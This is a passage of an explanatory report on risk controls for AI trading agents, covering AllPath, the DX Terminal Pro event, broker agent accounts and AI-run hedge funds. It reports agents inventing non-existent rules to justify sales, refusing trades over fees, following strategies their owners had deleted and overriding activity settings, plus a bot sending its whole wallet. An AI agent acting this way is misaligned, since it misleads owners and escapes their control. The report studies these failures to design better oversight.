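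Only a person can reset the breaker, so a lucky day in the market cannot restore the agent's autonomy. In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) propose the same arrangement for AI agents in general, in which software withdraws autonomy automatically but restoring it requires a recorded human decision.

The breaker never tripped during the study, so how well it works is untested. It also depends on an accurate equity figure. The nightly review for 8 October included a warning that the position values it had received might not include that day's closing prices. Chip shares had fallen that day, Micron by almost 5%. If a breaker used out-of-date values, it could trip a day late.

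A drawdown also shows up only after the account has lost money, while some other signals can come earlier. Anthropic's coding agent goes back to manual approval after an automatic check has blocked three of its actions in a row, or 20 in one session. A trading system could similarly go back to manual approval when the order gate blocks an unusual number of orders.

### What a risk officer must be able to see

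Zhang and Li list 20 defects and incidents, six of which appeared while the system was running. In several of them the controls were sound, but the operator saw wrong or incomplete information.

The most serious involved strategies that nobody was monitoring. The rules engine checks only strategies whose status is active. For days, all four strategies in use were still marked as drafts, so none of their stop-losses could work, but every screen displayed the strategies as normal. If one of them had held 40 shares bought at $200, with a stop-loss at $170, a fall to $150 would have cost $2,000 instead of about $1,200.

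The rule that only a person may activate a strategy contributed to this problem. It prevents the agent from switching off its own monitoring, but it also leaves protection off if the person forgets to switch it on. The operator eventually found the problem by hand. AllPath now labels such strategies "not monitored" wherever they appear and displays the time of the engine's last check. The most useful version of this display for a risk officer would be a list of every open position without a working stop-loss.

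The second incident happened during the autonomous period, when AllPath sent option orders while the market was closed. The broker's replies looked successful, so AllPath logged orders that never existed. It also marked five rules as used, so they would not fire again until someone re-armed them. If such a rule is meant to close a position, the account is left holding the position without the instruction to sell it.

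No code check caught this, and the operator noticed it only by reading the system's journal. AllPath now treats a reply without an order number as an error. Comparing the journal with the broker's own list of orders would have exposed the missing trades regardless of how the broker worded its replies. ESMA's *Algorithmic trading* (2017) says one reason European firms must make such comparisons is to find discrepancies early and keep exposure figures accurate, so that alerts arrive before a firm breaches its limits.

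In another case, the system displayed the time of an order as the time of the trade. The operator believed an order had filled at 4:27 p.m. on a Monday, after the market had closed, but it filled at 9:34 on Tuesday morning. For 17 hours, the operator was wrong about what the account held. If the order was a sale, a risk officer in that position would have thought exposure had already fallen, when the account was still open to bad news overnight.

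A fourth incident left a trade half closed when a program that AllPath needed for trading options disappeared from the computer. The account had already sold the shares in a combined position of shares and options, but it could not sell the options for another two and a half hours. The system made 18 failed attempts before the sales went through. The order gate would have allowed the sales, but the software could not reach the broker. A risk officer needs an urgent alert when an order to reduce risk fails, separate from routine trading system errors.

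The European Commission regulation requires a firm to be able to calculate its outstanding exposure in real time, along with that of each trader and client. AllPath's incidents suggest that the officer needs to see, next to that total, the time of the latest prices, which protective rules are working and which the agent has recently loosened.

### One person in every role

AllPath keeps the order gate's caps out of the agent's control, but not the owner's. Zhang owned the holdings behind the shadow account, approved the strategies, set the caps and had the authority to reset the breaker. He also helped judge how well the arrangement worked. The dates and counts come from the system's records, but he and Li chose which incidents to highlight and how to interpret them.

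This matters most when the owner and the agent agree. The operator was more cautious than the agent about chip shares in August, so requiring his approval held exposure down. An owner excited by the same rally could have approved both purchases and then raised the order gate's caps on the settings page. AllPath would have recorded a human decision each time, and nobody independent would have questioned it.

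The study therefore tests human approval of an agent's strategy changes much more directly than it tests an independent risk veto. It covers one operator, one broker and one family of AI models over seven and a half weeks. To add a risk officer, the owner would have to give someone else control of the caps and the breaker's reset, and keep only the power to approve strategies. The officer would also need a cap on total exposure to shares, because without it they could refuse a large order but do little about many small ones that the owner and the agent both wanted.

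## DX Terminal Pro: owners who could pause an agent but not choose its trades

AllPath had one operator and traded simulated money. DX Terminal Pro, whose pre-launch tests appear in the worked example, was an event that ran for 21 days from 26 February 2026. Its 3,505 agents traded their owners' real money with no human approval queue for orders. Owners could configure an agent, pause it and withdraw unspent money, but they could not place an ordinary trade themselves.

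The research company DXRG built and ran the event, and its staff published the main study of it in April. Each owner put ether, a cryptocurrency, into a vault, a program on a blockchain that holds assets and enforces rules about who may move them. The agent could swap the ether for any of 12 memecoins, tokens with no business behind them whose prices depend mostly on the attention they attract. Barton and colleagues report more than 5,000 ether of capital and about $20 million of trading. Each swap carried a 2.3% fee, and fees totaled roughly $460,000. Every agent used the same 235-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, and DXRG did not change the model or the surrounding software during the event.

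Most owners lost money. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, September 2026) reported that 16.2% of vaults finished in profit and that the median return was 0.492 times the money put in, a loss of about half. Yet owners as a group withdrew 92% of the ether they had deposited. The group total can be much higher than the median because it gives more weight to large vaults and may include ether that owners took out before an agent spent it. Neither figure shows whether the agents chose badly, since no human traders bought the same tokens for comparison.

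### Who controlled what

Owners had five settings, each from 1 to 5, for how often the agent traded, how risky its tokens were, how much it spent per trade, how long it held a token and how widely it spread the money. They could write strategies in ordinary language, each with a priority and an expiry time. They also set a maximum trade size and a maximum slippage.

The agent had far fewer rights. The blockchain account that sent its orders could swap tokens, but it could not withdraw money, change the owner's settings or strategies, or transfer ownership of the vault. The agent could not raise its own limit on trade size.

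Despite the ban on human trading, an owner could request a specific trade, though the model still had to interpret the request and act on it. DXRG's instructions to the model listed "buy now", "sell 50%" and "liquidate" as examples of strategies to carry out immediately if they were feasible and had high priority.

An AI agent could also operate the owner's controls in place of a human. skills.sh's *DX Terminal Pro* is a file of instructions that lets a general-purpose AI agent operate a vault with the owner's private key, the secret code that proves ownership. An agent with that key could raise the trade limit, add money or rewrite the strategies. The file had only three weekly installs, so few owners are likely to have used it, but any who did could have left one AI agent in charge of another's limits.

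### From the owner's settings to a completed trade

Suppose a vault holds 2 ether, and its owner has capped each trade at 50% of the available ether and slippage at 2%.

1. The owner's settings and strategies are on the blockchain. About every five minutes, DXRG's software reads the latest version and combines it with market data, the vault's holdings and the agent's recent decisions in a new set of instructions.
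2. The model must respond with exactly one action: buy, sell or observe (do nothing). It proposes spending 1.5 ether on a token.
3. Code checks the proposal. The cap is 1 ether, so the trade cannot go through. In the next cycle the model proposes 0.8 ether, which passes.
4. The software submits the swap to a trading pool. If the price has moved by more than 2% since the decision, the swap fails.
5. The software logs the result, and the next cycle starts with 1.2 ether and the new tokens.

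Some of the limits in this cycle were only instructions:

| Limit | How it applied |
|---|---|
| The five settings | Instructions to the model |
| The owner's written strategies | Instructions to the model |
| Waiting times, such as about 40 minutes between selling a token and buying it again | Instructions to the model |
| Maximum trade size, from 5% to 100% of available ether | Enforced by code |
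| Maximum slippage, from 0.1% to 50% | Enforced by code |
| Approved tokens and sufficient balance | Enforced by code |

Barton and colleagues report that 99.9% of the transactions that passed the checks and went to the blockchain settled successfully. That figure excludes proposals the checks rejected, and it doesn't measure whether the trades were good decisions.

None of the owner's enforced settings capped the total amount the vault held in tokens. Even with the trade limit at its minimum of 5%, an agent could spend 5% of the vault's ether, then 5% of what remained, and so on. After *n* purchases it would have spent 1 − 0.95ⁿ of the ether. At 15 purchases an hour, the most DXRG allowed, that is 54% after one hour and 90% after three. AllPath's order gate likewise did not cap the total amount held in shares.

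An owner could try to cap the total at risk with a written instruction. For instance, the example strategy on skills.sh tells the agent to keep 20% of its ether idle. But DXRG's instructions told agents never to sell solely to restore a buffer or reserve, so an agent that had spent the 20% might not have rebuilt it. An owner with 1 ether could enforce the same limit by depositing only 0.8, because the agent could not borrow or sell short and so could lose no more than the deposit.

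### How closely agents followed their settings

On average, the settings changed agents' behavior as intended. Agents at the lowest activity setting traded in 2.8% of cycles, and those at the highest in 16.8%. Agents at the lowest trade-size setting spent about 2% of their available ether per purchase, compared with about 95% at the highest. The settings for holding time and diversification had weaker effects, partly because other safety rules also influenced when agents sold.

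These averages don't guarantee that a particular agent obeyed its owner. Barton and colleagues report in the follow-up that when owners chose the lowest activity setting but wrote strategies that insisted on trading, their agents traded in 3.95% of cycles instead of 1.51%. In DXRG's next system, which had the same five settings, written strategies routinely overrode the activity setting. An owner moving from one system to the other could have kept the same settings and got a much busier agent.

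Owners who gave specific instructions, such as when to sell, made a profit 4.2 times as often as those who asked the agent to outperform or pick winners. DXRG did not assign instructions at random, so this difference may reflect the owners more than their instructions. Someone who writes a clear exit rule may also know more about trading.

### Failures and repairs

DXRG revised its instructions to the model 24 times in the three weeks before launch. It tested versions on live-like agents and on 3,000 saved scenarios, which let the team compare two versions under the same market conditions. These comparisons are stronger evidence about the software than the event's results are.

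| What agents did in tests | What DXRG changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Justified sales with rules that did not exist, such as "Rule A" | Removed law-like wording, banned invented rules and described past decisions as context | Fell from 57% to 3% of sales |
| Declined to trade because of fees | Presented fees alongside typical daily price moves of 10–50% | Fell from 32.5% to under 10% of decisions to do nothing |
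| Sold a token that was about to be eliminated, although holders would receive compensation | Explained the compensation before the price crash | Share of capital invested rose from 42.9% to 78.0% |
| Traded less at the highest activity setting than at the middle one | Removed numerical minimums for how often to do nothing | Higher settings again produced more trades |

The third failure came from an unusual rule under which DXRG periodically eliminated the token with the lowest market value and compensated its holders with another token. In one test, the price of the token due for elimination crashed. Agents treated the crash as a reason to sell and sent 4,938 sell orders in three hours, although holding could have paid more.

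DXRG counted the rise in invested capital as a success, and it may have been one for agents that had misread the rules. A risk officer might have viewed it differently, since it also exposed a larger share of each owner's money to memecoins. DXRG, which staged the event, wrote the instructions that influenced how readily agents spent, and it had a reason to want an active market.

The repairs also worked less well with real money. During the event, invented claims appeared in 13.3% of trades at first and 6.1% by the end, and in 41% to 54% of decisions to do nothing. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 3% from testing, which covered only sales, but they show that better instructions did not eliminate the problem.

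### Pausing, lowering a setting and liquidating

A worried owner could intervene in several ways during the event. Barton and colleagues list pausing and emergency liquidation among the controls that operated outside the model, but they don't explain how these worked or say how often owners used them. Part of the comparison below is therefore inferred from the rest of the design. For example, owners could not place ordinary trades, so while an agent was paused, the only way to sell its tokens was liquidation.

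| Owner's action | Tokens already held | New purchases | The agent's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower a risk setting | Stay, unless the agent decides to sell | Continue under the new setting | Continues |
| Withdraw unspent ether | Stay | Only with money from later sales | Continues |
| Pause the agent | Stay at full size | Stop | Not reported |
| Emergency liquidation | Sold for ether | Not reported | Not reported |

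Suppose a vault holds 0.8 ether's worth of tokens and 0.2 unspent ether. If the tokens fall by 30%, the owner loses 0.24 ether. Pausing the agent just before the fall would not prevent that loss, and would stop the agent from selling on the way down. Liquidating instead would avoid the loss but cost about 0.018 ether in fees, plus any slippage.

Lowering the risk preference from 5 to 1 might not help either. That setting mainly guided which tokens the agent considered. High levels allowed newly launched and little-traded tokens, while low levels favoured tokens with a track record. DXRG also instructed agents to sell only for a specific reason, such as a stop-loss or an owner's strategy, and did not list a lower risk setting as one.

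Withdrawing unspent ether was the closest an owner could get to a clamp. It limited how much more the agent could buy but left the agent running. If the agent later sold 0.3 ether of tokens, the owner could withdraw that too, but only before the agent spent it, perhaps five minutes later. DXRG (2026) advertised at the launch that owners could withdraw their capital at any time, but money already in tokens could be withdrawn only after the tokens were sold.

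None of the listed controls let an owner sell a fixed fraction of the tokens. To halve exposure, as the officer did in the worked example, an owner would have had to write "sell 50%" as a high-priority strategy and rely on the model to do it.

### Telling an agent about risk and limiting it in code

DXRG's next system allows a more direct comparison between instructions and code. From June 2026, hundreds of agents traded perpetual futures, contracts that let a trader bet on a price with borrowed money. If the price moves far enough against the trader, the exchange closes the position, often at a heavy loss. Most of the accounts used simulated money.

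DXRG tried to make agents more careful by requiring them to calculate, before opening a position, how far the price was from the point at which the exchange would forcibly close it. Agents did so in only 45.0% of cases, and they took positions of the same size anyway. The exchange forcibly closed 5.8% of the positions whose agents had stated the distance, compared with 1.2% of the others. Barton and colleagues suggest that agents stated the distance mostly when they were already trading aggressively, so the calculation probably did not cause the extra losses.

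The agents also failed to adjust their leverage for volatility. Their median leverage was 5 in both the calmest markets and the most volatile, where prices moved almost six times as much. The owner's risk setting clearly affected leverage, but market conditions barely did.

Barton and colleagues estimate that automatically closing each position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the result by an average of 0.39 percentage points per position. About 60% of that improvement would have come from avoiding forced closures. The agents would still have lost money overall, because automatic exits would have limited losses on bad trades without helping the agents choose better ones.

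In one 48-hour period, a software error left 24 of 35 new positions without their protective orders. DXRG proposes opening a position and placing its protective orders in a single step, so that a position cannot open without them.

An agent can keep following an instruction after its owner deletes it. One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its owner had removed, and still cited the strategy three weeks later. An owner who changes an agent's instructions to reduce risk therefore has to check that the agent's trades have changed too.

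### A role that can only reduce risk

Nobody in DX Terminal Pro had the job of independently limiting exposure. The owner chose the strategy, set the limits and stood to gain from the trades, while DXRG wrote the code, enforced the limits and studied the results. The event therefore can't show whether an outsider would have stepped in sooner than the owners, or whether doing so would have saved money.

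Some other blockchain vaults have a separate role of this kind. Morpho's *Act as a Sentinel in the Curator App*, a guide from a crypto lending platform, describes a "Sentinel" who can lower the caps on a vault's investments, cancel pending changes and move assets back to the vault's idle balance. The Sentinel cannot raise a cap or invest money. In DX Terminal Pro, someone with similar powers could have capped a vault's token holdings at 0.4 ether and let the agent choose which tokens to keep.

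Vaults can also make it easier to reduce risk than to restore it. OpenZeppelin (2025), a security firm, audited a vault in which a guardian could pause the system immediately, but only a different role could restart it, after a one-day delay. The delay gives other people time to object to a restart.

A pause can trap money, though. In vaults run by Superform, another crypto platform, a pause can block customers' withdrawals and does not unwind existing positions. Getting the money out requires a separate emergency procedure, and any exit that depends on a paused operation stays blocked. Anyone who can order a pause needs to know which exits it would block.

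### When thousands of agents make the same trade

Limits on individual vaults also left a risk that no single owner could control. On the third day, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought a token called FEET within one hour. The agents did not communicate with each other, but they used the same model and saw the same market data. Each purchase made the token look more popular to the next agent.

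Agents crowded into sales as well. In the largest wave, they sold a token called POOPCOIN 438 times, with a median gap of 9.5 seconds between sales. If an owner took five minutes to notice and press the liquidation button, about 30 other sales could have gone through first. By then the price might have been much lower, even if the vault had stayed within every limit.

A risk officer for the whole platform could have watched the agents' combined holdings and capped the total in any one token. Such a cap might matter less in a larger market. DX Terminal Pro had only 12 tokens at the start and no human buyers, so the agents had few tokens to choose from and could sell only to each other.

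## Agent accounts at Coinbase, Robinhood and other brokers

In 2026 brokers began letting ordinary customers connect an AI agent to an account and have it trade. Moomoo opened its accounts to agents in April, Robinhood in May and Coinbase in June. By September, 7 of 14 brokers reviewed by the website StockBrokers.com ran their own connection for agents, according to Wang and Saxena. Moomoo's US chief executive told the Wall Street Journal, in an article carried by the Hindustan Times, that agents could account for about 20% of the firm's trading volume by the end of the year.

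The agent usually runs on an outside AI service such as Claude or ChatGPT. The customer logs in to the broker, approves the connection and tells the agent what to do. The agent's orders go to the broker, which can run an order gate on its own computers. The customer sets most of the gate's limits.

### Coinbase's limits

Coinbase is a cryptocurrency exchange that also offers US stocks and futures. When it launched its agent service in June, Coinbase compared it to handing over a gift card instead of a bank account. At that point customers could confine an agent to a separate portfolio, but limits on the size of its trades were still to come. They arrived on 11 November, when Coinbase introduced three controls:

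- The customer can cap the dollar value of each order.
- The customer can cap the total value of all orders over the last 24 hours.
- The customer can choose a percentage loss at which the agent has to stop trading. As PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026) reports, trading resumes only when the customer turns it back on in the Coinbase app.

Coinbase's servers check every new or edited order and reject any that would exceed either of the two caps, with an error message that gives the amount still available. They also reject any order whose value they can't determine. The agent can read its limits but can't change them. The Paypers, a payments news site, reports that accessing the settings requires the customer's password and two-factor authentication.

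These caps apply only if the customer sets them. Coinbase values an order when the agent submits it and leaves out fees, so an order to buy at the market price can cost more than the cap. The agent can avoid this by stating the purchase in dollars rather than coins.

### A volume cap does not limit exposure

Suppose a customer puts $10,000 into a portfolio for an agent, with caps of $500 per order and $1,000 per 24 hours, and a loss stop at 5%. The agent buys as much of one coin as it can each day. The table ignores fees and assumes the coin's price stays the same.

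| | Bought that day | Coins held | Cash left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $9,000 |
| Day 5 | $1,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Day 10 | $1,000 | $10,000 | $0 |

Every order was within both caps, yet the agent put the whole portfolio into one coin. The caps limited how quickly exposure grew but not its total size.

The coin then falls by 5%, and the loss stop halts the agent with the portfolio at about $9,500, all of it still in the coin. If the price falls another 30% before the customer looks at the app, the portfolio drops to $6,650, a total loss of $3,350. The loss stop prevented new purchases, which the agent had no cash left to make, and it also kept the agent from selling.

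A clamp at $4,000 would have left $6,000 in cash, and the same price falls would have cost $1,340. Coinbase's three controls don't include such a clamp, but a customer can get much the same result by putting only $4,000 into the agent's portfolio.

The point at which the loss stop triggers also depends on the value it is measured from. If a $10,000 portfolio grows to $15,000, a 5% stop measured from that peak would trigger at $14,250, while one measured from the original $10,000 would trigger at $9,500. PYMNTS and The Paypers describe the threshold as a percentage loss without giving the starting point, so a customer would need to confirm it before relying on the stop to protect earlier gains.

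A volume cap is still useful, because it gives the customer time to react. If the customer checks the account every three days, the agent can add at most about $3,000 of exposure between checks. The cap also limits how much the agent can waste on fees. At an assumed fee of 0.5%, an agent that trades $1,000 a day costs $5 a day, while one that trades the whole $10,000 portfolio twice a day costs $100. The second agent could spend a tenth of the portfolio on fees in ten days, even if none of its coins lost value.

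### Getting out of a position

A good gate makes it easy to reduce risk. Coinbase's caps never block a cancellation, and they don't apply to closing a position or to stop-loss orders attached to a purchase. An agent that has used up its daily volume can still close a futures position. AllPath's daily limit on the number of trades, by contrast, could have prevented its agent from closing a losing option position until morning.

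It is less clear whether an ordinary sale of coins counts as closing a position. If it doesn't, the agent in the example would need ten days to sell $10,000 of coins under its $1,000 daily cap. The customer could sell the coins themselves or raise the cap, but only if they were awake and paying attention.

A customer can also set a cap to zero, which Coinbase says pauses all of an agent's orders. Since the caps don't apply to closing a position, a zero cap might work like reduce-only mode for futures. A customer should test this with a small position before relying on it.

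### When a separate portfolio works

Coinbase recommends creating a separate portfolio for the agent and funding it only with money the customer is willing to risk. If the agent only buys coins outright, it can't lose more than the portfolio contains.

The protection depends on giving the agent access to that portfolio alone. Coinbase's caps don't cover transfers between a customer's own portfolios, so an agent with access to two could refill the first from the second. US futures are available only in the customer's default portfolio, so an agent that trades them can't be confined this way. A limit also matters more for futures, because traders can lose money on positions much larger than their deposit.

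Customers may not hear about the separate portfolio. Coinbase also publishes a setup guide for AI agents, which tells them to explain the option if the user asks about limiting access, seeing their portfolios or creating one, and adds, "Don't bring this up otherwise." Someone who relies on the agent to set up the connection could easily give it access to everything.

### Who approves the orders

Whether a person has to approve each order at Coinbase depends on how the agent connects. In the official ChatGPT plugin, every order brings up a confirmation card, and Coinbase executes nothing until the customer accepts it. The Paypers' *Coinbase launches trading plugin for ChatGPT* notes that the older custom connection to ChatGPT did not require approval for each trade. Both routes remain available, and the caps apply to both, so a $500 cap still protects a customer who accepts a $5,000 order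 without checking it.

The plugin also requires the customer to confirm cancellations, so an agent can't withdraw a bad order until the customer responds, even though the caps alone would let the cancellation through immediately.

Without a card, what happens to an order depends partly on the AI model. In Coinbase's tests, Claude showed a preview and asked for confirmation in the chat, while ChatGPT placed the order in one step. The desktop version of Claude refused most orders that the web version would place. These differences come from the models' behaviour, and an update could change them without the customer doing anything.

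### Robinhood, Public, SoFi and Webull

Robinhood lets an agent trade only in a separate account set up for it, but the agent can see the balances, positions and transactions in all of the customer's Robinhood accounts, according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*. When it announced the service, Robinhood (2026) said that customers would be notified of every trade and could disconnect the agent with one tap.

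Robinhood advertises trade approvals on by default on its main page for the product, *Put institutional power to work*. According to the comparison website Finder, that default applies to agents built inside Robinhood's app. An outside agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it to.

In August 2026 Finder reviewed the disclosures of five companies that offer trading agents or ways to connect them. The entries for Public, SoFi and Webull below come from that review. "None listed" means Finder mentioned no such protection, though the company may still have one.

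| Company | Separate funding | Human approval | Alerts and stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coinbase | Optional, for coins only | Every order in the ChatGPT plugin, but not on a custom connection | Loss stop, zero cap, or revoking access |
| Robinhood | Required | On by default for in-app agents, optional for outside agents | Alert for every trade, one-tap disconnect |
| Public | None listed | Customer approves each agent before it starts | None listed |
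| SoFi (through Composer) | None listed | Customer sets the trading rules in advance | None listed |
| Webull | None described: the agent connects to the main account | None listed | None listed |

Features change quickly, and reviews can be wrong about them. In August, Finder listed trade-size caps among Coinbase's protections, about three months before Coinbase released the caps.

Separate funding is the most valuable protection in the table because it works even if the customer never looks at the account. An alert arrives after the trade and helps only if someone reads it. Approving an agent before it starts, as at Public, lets the customer check the plan but not what the agent later does. SoFi's customers can test their rules against past prices, but a rule that did well in a rising market may not have been tested in a crash.

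Disconnecting an agent, like using a kill switch, leaves its positions open. Robinhood offers a one-tap disconnect but warns that AI-driven strategies may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time. At Coinbase, clearing the chat or deleting the agent's instructions doesn't end its access, so the customer has to revoke the connection in the account's security settings.

All five companies put the risk of trading losses on the customer. Robinhood states that it does not control, supervise, monitor or audit outside agents. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation covers up to $500,000 per customer when a US brokerage fails and assets are missing, but it does not cover a fall in an investment's value or a trade the customer never intended.

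LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis of Robinhood's disclosures, argues that a contract with customers doesn't resolve the harder regulatory questions. Foster and Sherman had put some of those questions to the SEC in June, and Finder found no report of a public reply by August.

### How common enforced limits are

Wang and Saxena's October 2026 survey covered more than these companies. It found that 10 of 22 order-placing systems enforced a limit outside the model and that 17 of 26 could trade with no mandatory human step. Wang and Saxena screened 765 projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, along with brokers' documentation and academic research. They scored all eight broker interfaces and both academic systems they found, every open-source project with at least 20 stars (a rough sign of popularity), and nine less popular ones. For each system, they classified 18 safeguards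 as enforced outside the model, dependent on the model, or undocumented.

The survey relied on public evidence, so a broker with an unpublished limit would look worse than it is. It also predates Coinbase's November controls.

Many of the existing limits apply to the size of an order rather than the possible loss. Only 4 of the 22 systems calculated the maximum loss and enforced a limit on it before opening a position. Thirteen of the 26, including six of the eight broker interfaces, allowed trades with unlimited possible losses, such as selling someone the right to buy shares at a fixed price without owning the shares. The loss on such a trade keeps growing if the share price keeps rising.

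At tastytrade, the agent must request a trial run of an order and then submit the resulting code within 60 seconds. Because the agent does both steps, this confirms only that the two requests match. It is a weak form of separation of duties, since no second party looks at the order. The agent can sell uncovered options if the customer's account allows it.

Alpaca's interface has no confirmation step, so an agent there can act faster than one whose orders need approval. But the broker rejects uncovered options orders from every customer, which prevents the agent from making the most dangerous trades.

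Robinhood's documents were inconsistent about what its agents could do. One support article said they could buy options, which risks only the purchase price. According to the order tool's documentation, they could also sell some options backed by cash or shares. Selling an option backed by cash can lose far more than the price collected for it, a risk that a customer who had read only the support article would not expect.

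### Lobstar Wilde

On 22 February 2026, within three days of going live, an AI trading bot named Lobstar Wilde tried to send a small cryptocurrency tip to a stranger on X. It instead sent everything it held, which it valued at about $250,000. Finder reports that an OpenAI employee had built the bot days earlier, told it to "make no mistakes" and given it $50,000.

A limit on market exposure would not have prevented this transfer. Giving away coins lowers exposure, so a gate that checked only whether an order reduced the money at risk would have let it through. A loss stop would have triggered only after the coins were gone.

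The bot needed a cap on each transfer. With a $100 limit, the same mistake would have cost at most $100. It also needed a daily cap, in case it sent a hundred such tips in a row. A cap on the wallet would have rejected the transfer however fast it happened, and an approval rule would have held it until a person saw the amount. Finder concludes instead that the usual advice, including spending limits and manual approval, would not have stopped the bot, because the mistake took only seconds. That speed is a good argument against relying on alerts, but not against caps or approval rules.

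Coinbase's agent tools can't send money out of a customer's account, except to pay approved data providers up to $5 at a time in a digital currency tied to the dollar. This restriction would have blocked both Lobstar Wilde's transfer and the intended tip. But the $5 limit applies to each payment, and Coinbase's servers don't enforce a total budget written in the agent's instructions. An agent stuck in a loop could make 200 payments and spend $1,000 unless another control stopped it.

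A separate account limits the loss to what it holds on the day of the mistake, which can be more than the original deposit. In this case, the bot lost about five times the $50,000 it had started with, because the wallet's value had grown and nobody had moved the excess elsewhere. A customer who wants to risk only $50,000 has to withdraw the gains as they build up.

### The customer as risk officer

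At these brokers, the agent does not enforce its own limits, but the same customer owns the money, chooses the strategy and decides how much the agent may risk. Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers to set some limits of their own, but those exist mainly to protect the broker.

One good reason to leave the decision with customers is that they are risking their own money, unlike the staff at Credit Suisse, who could give a client another month at the bank's expense. Customers also know things the broker doesn't, such as whether they'll need the money for rent. And a broker that earns a fee on every trade would have a conflict of interest if it set the customer's volume cap, since a higher cap could bring in more fees.

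An outside risk officer would also cost too much for most small accounts. At $50 an hour, one hour of review a month costs $600 a year, or 20% of a $3,000 account. A cap enforced by the broker's servers costs the customer nothing and keeps working overnight.

The lack of an independent check becomes a problem when a customer wants to raise the cap. Dean Ahrens, a 19-year-old investor, told the Wall Street Journal that an agent trading options had turned his $3,000 account at Public into $8,000 in a few months. One trade returned more than 500%, and he was considering using the agent in his overall portfolio. He may have found a good strategy, or he may have been lucky in a year when chip shares soared. At a bank, someone who had no part in those gains could assess which it was before giving the agent more money, but Ahrens has to judge it himself.

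Another trader, Angel Gutierrez, described his agent as "a software version of me with no emotions". Having no emotions may help the agent decide when to sell an option, but the person setting its limits still has them, and can raise the limits after a good week or remove a loss stop to try to win the money back. Neither Ahrens nor Gutierrez reported major losses or an agent going rogue, but a few customers who agreed to talk to a newspaper are weak evidence of how most people fare.

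A customer may also miss a risk that the agent has created. The Journal cites a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper that found that AI models asked for an investment strategy recommended concentrated portfolios, highly valued stocks and companies that were often in the news. Neither of Coinbase's caps would prevent an agent from gradually putting everything into three such companies. Customers cannot see from their own accounts whether other agents are crowding into the same shares, as agents did with tokens in DX Terminal Pro.

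The arrangement is reasonable for a small, separately funded account that can't borrow or make trades with unlimited losses. It becomes harder to defend as customers move more of their savings into agent accounts, because more money is at stake and the same person is still the only one checking it.

Brokers could improve risk control without hiring a risk officer for every customer. They could start every agent with a low cap instead of no cap, and apply cuts to the cap immediately but delay increases by a day, much as the vault audited by OpenZeppelin delayed a restart. They could also let a customer name a relative or friend who can lower the cap but can't trade, withdraw money or raise the cap again. Coinbase said in October that it had adapted its systems, originally built for individuals, to support businesses with several users. With a similar feature for personal accounts, customers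 would have to convince a second person before putting more money at risk.

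## Hedge funds run by AI and what supervisors ask of them

Hedge funds invest mainly for institutions and wealthy people. Unlike customers who connect an agent to Coinbase or Robinhood and set their own limits, these investors can't lower an AI's exposure themselves, so they depend on whoever has that authority inside the firm. Three American firms, Bridgewater, Poesis and Lumenai, have described funds in which AI does much of the work of choosing investments, and people have a different job at each firm.

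### Bridgewater: AI supplies the investment logic

Bridgewater Associates, one of the world's largest hedge fund firms, has built a system called artificial investment associate (AIA). AIA generates the investment logic for one of the firm's strategies, according to Bridgewater's *Risks Associated with Use of AI Tools*.

Basak (2024), in *Bridgewater starts $2 billion fund that uses machine learning for decision-making*, reported that Bridgewater tested the strategy from late 2023 with about $100 million from its main fund. In July 2024 it opened a separate fund with almost $2 billion from more than half a dozen clients. The small trial limited Bridgewater's exposure. If AIA had lost half the money, the loss would have been $50 million, less than 0.05% of the $108 billion Bridgewater managed at the time.

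Greg Jensen, who runs the fund, told Basak that people would help with risk management, data acquisition and trade execution. He said investors often asked, "How do you prevent the machine from getting out of control?" Neither Basak's article nor Bridgewater's disclosures mention a kill switch or identify anyone who can overrule AIA on exposure.

AIA's systems now manage billions of dollars, according to Bridgewater's *AIA Labs*, and the firm wants AIA to match or beat human experts at everything investors do. That could include deciding how much to risk, unless Bridgewater reserves that decision for people. The firm already uses AI tools in portfolio risk management, but people can still control the limits, because measuring a risk is separate from deciding how much of it to accept. However, if the same system picks the trades and measures their risk, one mistake can affect both. For example,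 if AIA wrongly predicts that two currencies will move in opposite directions, it may buy both and also report that they offset each other.

### Poesis: people approve every trade

Poesis is a ten-person firm in California founded by Alex Popa, a former partner at the investment firm Capital Group, and Charles Elkan, who used to lead machine learning at Goldman Sachs. According to HedgeCo.Net's *Goldman Sachs and Capital Group Veterans Will Open Poesis’s AI-Run Equity Strategy* (2026), AI agents research companies, suggest trades and advise on when to make them. People on the investment team, including Popa, set the rules on risk, and no trade goes out until they have checked and approved it.

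This is practical because the strategy trades rarely. It holds shares in 80 to 100 large American companies and aims to keep each holding for about three years. With 90 holdings, it would replace about 30 a year, which takes 30 sales and 30 purchases, or slightly more than one order a week. Adjusting existing positions adds to that, but even ten times as many orders would come to only two or three per trading day.

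Poesis may need faster decisions when markets are under stress, because it plans to cut its market exposure then, partly by shorting stock indices. Suppose the fund holds $100 million of shares and the agents propose a $50 million short position in an index. If the index falls 4% before anyone approves the trade, the delay costs the fund $2 million. The team could avoid this by approving the hedge in advance, with a maximum size and a list of the indices the agents may use.

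The strategy began trading in August 2026, so far with only the founders' money. It lost 0.3% in October, when the S&P 500 lost almost 1%. A single month is weak evidence of skill, and Zhu and Cai point out that even an audited record of trading real money does not show whether a strategy would work with larger sums. People familiar with Poesis's plans said it could eventually manage billions of dollars.

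Poesis intends to accept outside investors in early 2027, which will change its incentives. It will charge an annual management fee of 1% of the money it manages and a performance fee of 20% of the profits. On a $100 million fund that gains 10%, it would earn $1 million from the management fee and about $2 million from the performance fee. Halving the fund's exposure that year would halve the gain and reduce the performance fee by about $1 million. If the fund lost 20% instead, investors would lose $20 million, and Poesis would earn no performance fee but would not share the loss. The founders will bear losses on any of their own money they keep in the fund.

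Human approval restrains Poesis's agents, but the people who approve the trades also set the limits and run the strategy. With ten employees, the firm may struggle to spare one for an independent risk role. It could instead give an outside company the authority to lower the cap. RTS 6 similarly allows European firms to outsource their risk control function.

### Lumenai: AI agents as decision-makers

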